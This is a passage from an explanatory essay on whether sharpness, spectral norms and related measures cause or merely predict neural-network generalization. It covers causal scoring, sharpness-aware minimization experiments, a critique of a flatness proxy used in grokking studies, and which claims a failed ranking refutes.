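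Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that insisting on causal measures may rule out measures that work well in a range of situations. They also accept that several explanations can overlap. With few coordinates, the VC and margin explanations may both be correct.

### What the mutual information score assumes

Jiang and colleagues hoped their third score, based on conditional mutual information, would help distinguish a measure that influences the generalization gap from one that only correlates with it because both depend on a setting such as the learning rate.

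To interpret the result causally, Jiang and colleagues assume that hyperparameters affect generalization only through some measure. They imagine a large family of measures, one of which fully explains the generalization gap. The assumption is plausible for that one measure, since a learning rate can influence the error only through the network it produces, but it isn't plausible for an arbitrary measure under test. If the path norm, for example, doesn't fully explain the gap, the learning rate can change the gap in ways that bypass the path norm, and the test has to rule those out.

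Fixing at most two hyperparameters doesn't rule out measures that predict the generalization gap without causing it. Suppose we train eight networks, one for each combination of three on/off settings. Turning on the three settings lowers the gap by 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and lowers the sum of squared weights by 400, 200 and 100. Suppose also that the size of the weights has no influence on the gap. If we fix any two settings, each remaining pair of networks differs only in the third, and the network with the smaller sum of squared weights always has the smaller gap. The sum therefore gets a perfect score of 1 even though it doesn't influence the gap.

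Fixing all three settings would leave no pairs to compare. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the score would then be zero even for a true cause.

A true cause can also score zero when only two settings are fixed. For example, the number of weights can't vary once depth and width are fixed, so it scores exactly zero whether or not capacity affects generalization. The VC dimension scored zero in the 2019 study for this reason, so that score isn't evidence against the VC account, although the VC dimension's negative correlation with the gap is.

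A partial remedy is to compare networks that differ only in their random seed. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compares 50 such BERT models and finds that sharpness was essentially unrelated to their errors. In many collections, however, the generalization gaps of such networks are so similar that test noise would hide a modest effect.

### Changing sharpness instead of observing it

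The direct way to test a cause is to change it. Researchers have done this most often with sharpness, using a training method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Two of them, Mobahi and Neyshabur, had also worked on the 2019 ranking study. Instead of the loss at the current weights, SAM tries to minimize the worst loss nearby,

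$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\delta).$$

Each SAM training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Suppose two minima both have zero loss, and the loss at distance $w$ is $w^2$ for one and $25w^2$ for the other. With $\rho=0.1$, the highest losses within that distance are 0.01 and 0.25, so SAM favors the flatter minimum.

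SAM often improves accuracy on images. For this to be strong evidence that flatness helps, SAM must actually lower sharpness, and the improvement must come from the lower sharpness rather than from some other effect of the changed training steps. Wen, Li and Ma challenged this inference in a 2023 paper, *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization*.

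In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested whether SAM lowers sharpness. They trained residual networks, transformers and other image networks with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. For each of ten random seeds, all versions started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The regularized networks, including those trained with SAM, often both generalized better and ended up in sharper minima, including by two measures designed to ignore rescaling.

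This result undermines the usual explanation of SAM's success, although the result may depend on how one measures sharpness. One of the measures resembles SAM's own objective, but it averages over random directions at a distance of only $0.005\rho$. SAM might reduce the worst loss at distance $\rho$ while the loss rises more steeply close to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness predicts generalization much worse when the perturbations are tiny, so the difference in distance could matter. The experiment also doesn't show that sharp minima are good, because the regularizers may improve accuracy in some other way.

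A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that sharpness can change a great deal with the task while the generalization gap stays the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish points on an inner ring from points on an outer one, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, so the gap was always zero. Sharpness still rose as the rings got closer, presumably because the boundary between them had to be more precise.

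Theoretical counterexamples also show that reaching a flat minimum doesn't guarantee good generalization. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. A sharpness-aware version of gradient descent provably reaches a flat minimum on these problems, but on some of them it generalizes strictly worse than ordinary gradient descent or SGD. SAM may not reach a flat minimum, and it can also generalize worse. These are constructed cases, so they don't show that SAM is harmful in practice.

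When penalizing a measure fails to improve generalization, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because SGD may already regularize the measure implicitly. For example, SGD may keep sharpness so low that adding a penalty on it does nothing, even if low sharpness is essential for generalization.

One way around this is to push the measure in the direction that should make generalization worse. If SGD generalizes because it keeps networks flat, preventing flatness should hurt generalization. Han, Adilova and colleagues tried this in 2025 on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and learns to generalize only much later. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that preventing the network from becoming flatter hindered its move from memorization to generalization. This is a better test than SAM in one respect, because the theory predicts a large harmful effect,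 which implicit regularization can't hide.

But the intervention may not have changed flatness alone. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined the quantity that Han and colleagues raised during training. For a single example it is

$$B=\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2\,\bigl(1-\lVert p\rVert_2^2\bigr),$$

where $W$ holds the last layer's weights, $h$ the inputs to that layer and $p$ the predicted probabilities. It is a valid upper limit on a measure called relative flatness, which, despite its name, is larger for sharper networks. But adding the same numbers to the weights of every class changes $B$ without changing any prediction. Take two classes and a single input to the last layer, with weights of 1 and −1. The squared norm is 2. If we add 10 to both weights, they become 11 and 9, and the squared norm becomes 202. The difference between the two scores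 is the same as before, and so are the probabilities, but $B$ is 101 times as large.

This affects training as well as measurement. Opazo took 45 trained networks, made a copy of each with identical predictions but a value of $B$ 100 times as large, and applied one training step that included $B$ to both. The two networks diverged in all 45 pairs. Networks trained on subtraction disagreed with their copies on 15–21% of predictions after that step. When Opazo removed the shared part of the weights from the formula, the pairs did not diverge. The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. The shared part raised $B$ by only 10–12% at the start of an ordinary training experiment, although training that rewards a large $B$ also makes the shared part grow.

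In longer runs on CIFAR-10, raising $B$ lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimizer settings as planned. So the intervention clearly harms learning, but in these runs it did not consistently delay generalization after the network had memorized its data, which is the effect that matters for grokking. Opazo concludes that the experiments don't resolve whether flatness is necessary for generalization.

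### What a failed ranking can refute

The poor ranking by the spectral bound affects some claims about spectral norms much more than others:

| Claim | Effect of the 2019 result |
|---|---|
| The gap is below the bound with high probability | None, because only gaps above their bounds could contradict it |
| A small enough spectral complexity guarantees a small gap | Little, unless the claim states how small is enough |
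| Spectral complexity is one of several causes of the gap | Weakens it, but other causes may have outweighed this one |
| Differences in spectral complexity explain most differences in the gap among ordinary networks | Refutes it for the networks in the study |
| The network with the smaller spectral complexity always has the smaller gap | Refutes it, and one clear counterexample would have been enough |

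Most people would take "spectral norms explain generalization" to mean the fourth claim. To defend that claim after a failed ranking, a theorist has to argue that the studied networks are unusual or that the measure misrepresents the theory. Either could be true, but if a theorist blames something different after each failure, the theory soon makes no predictions about networks.

A good defense of a theory leads to a new prediction that could also fail. The suggestion that dropout distorts the norms was such a defense, because it implied that the spectral measures would do better on networks trained without dropout. But they also did poorly on the networks that Dziugaite and colleagues trained without dropout.
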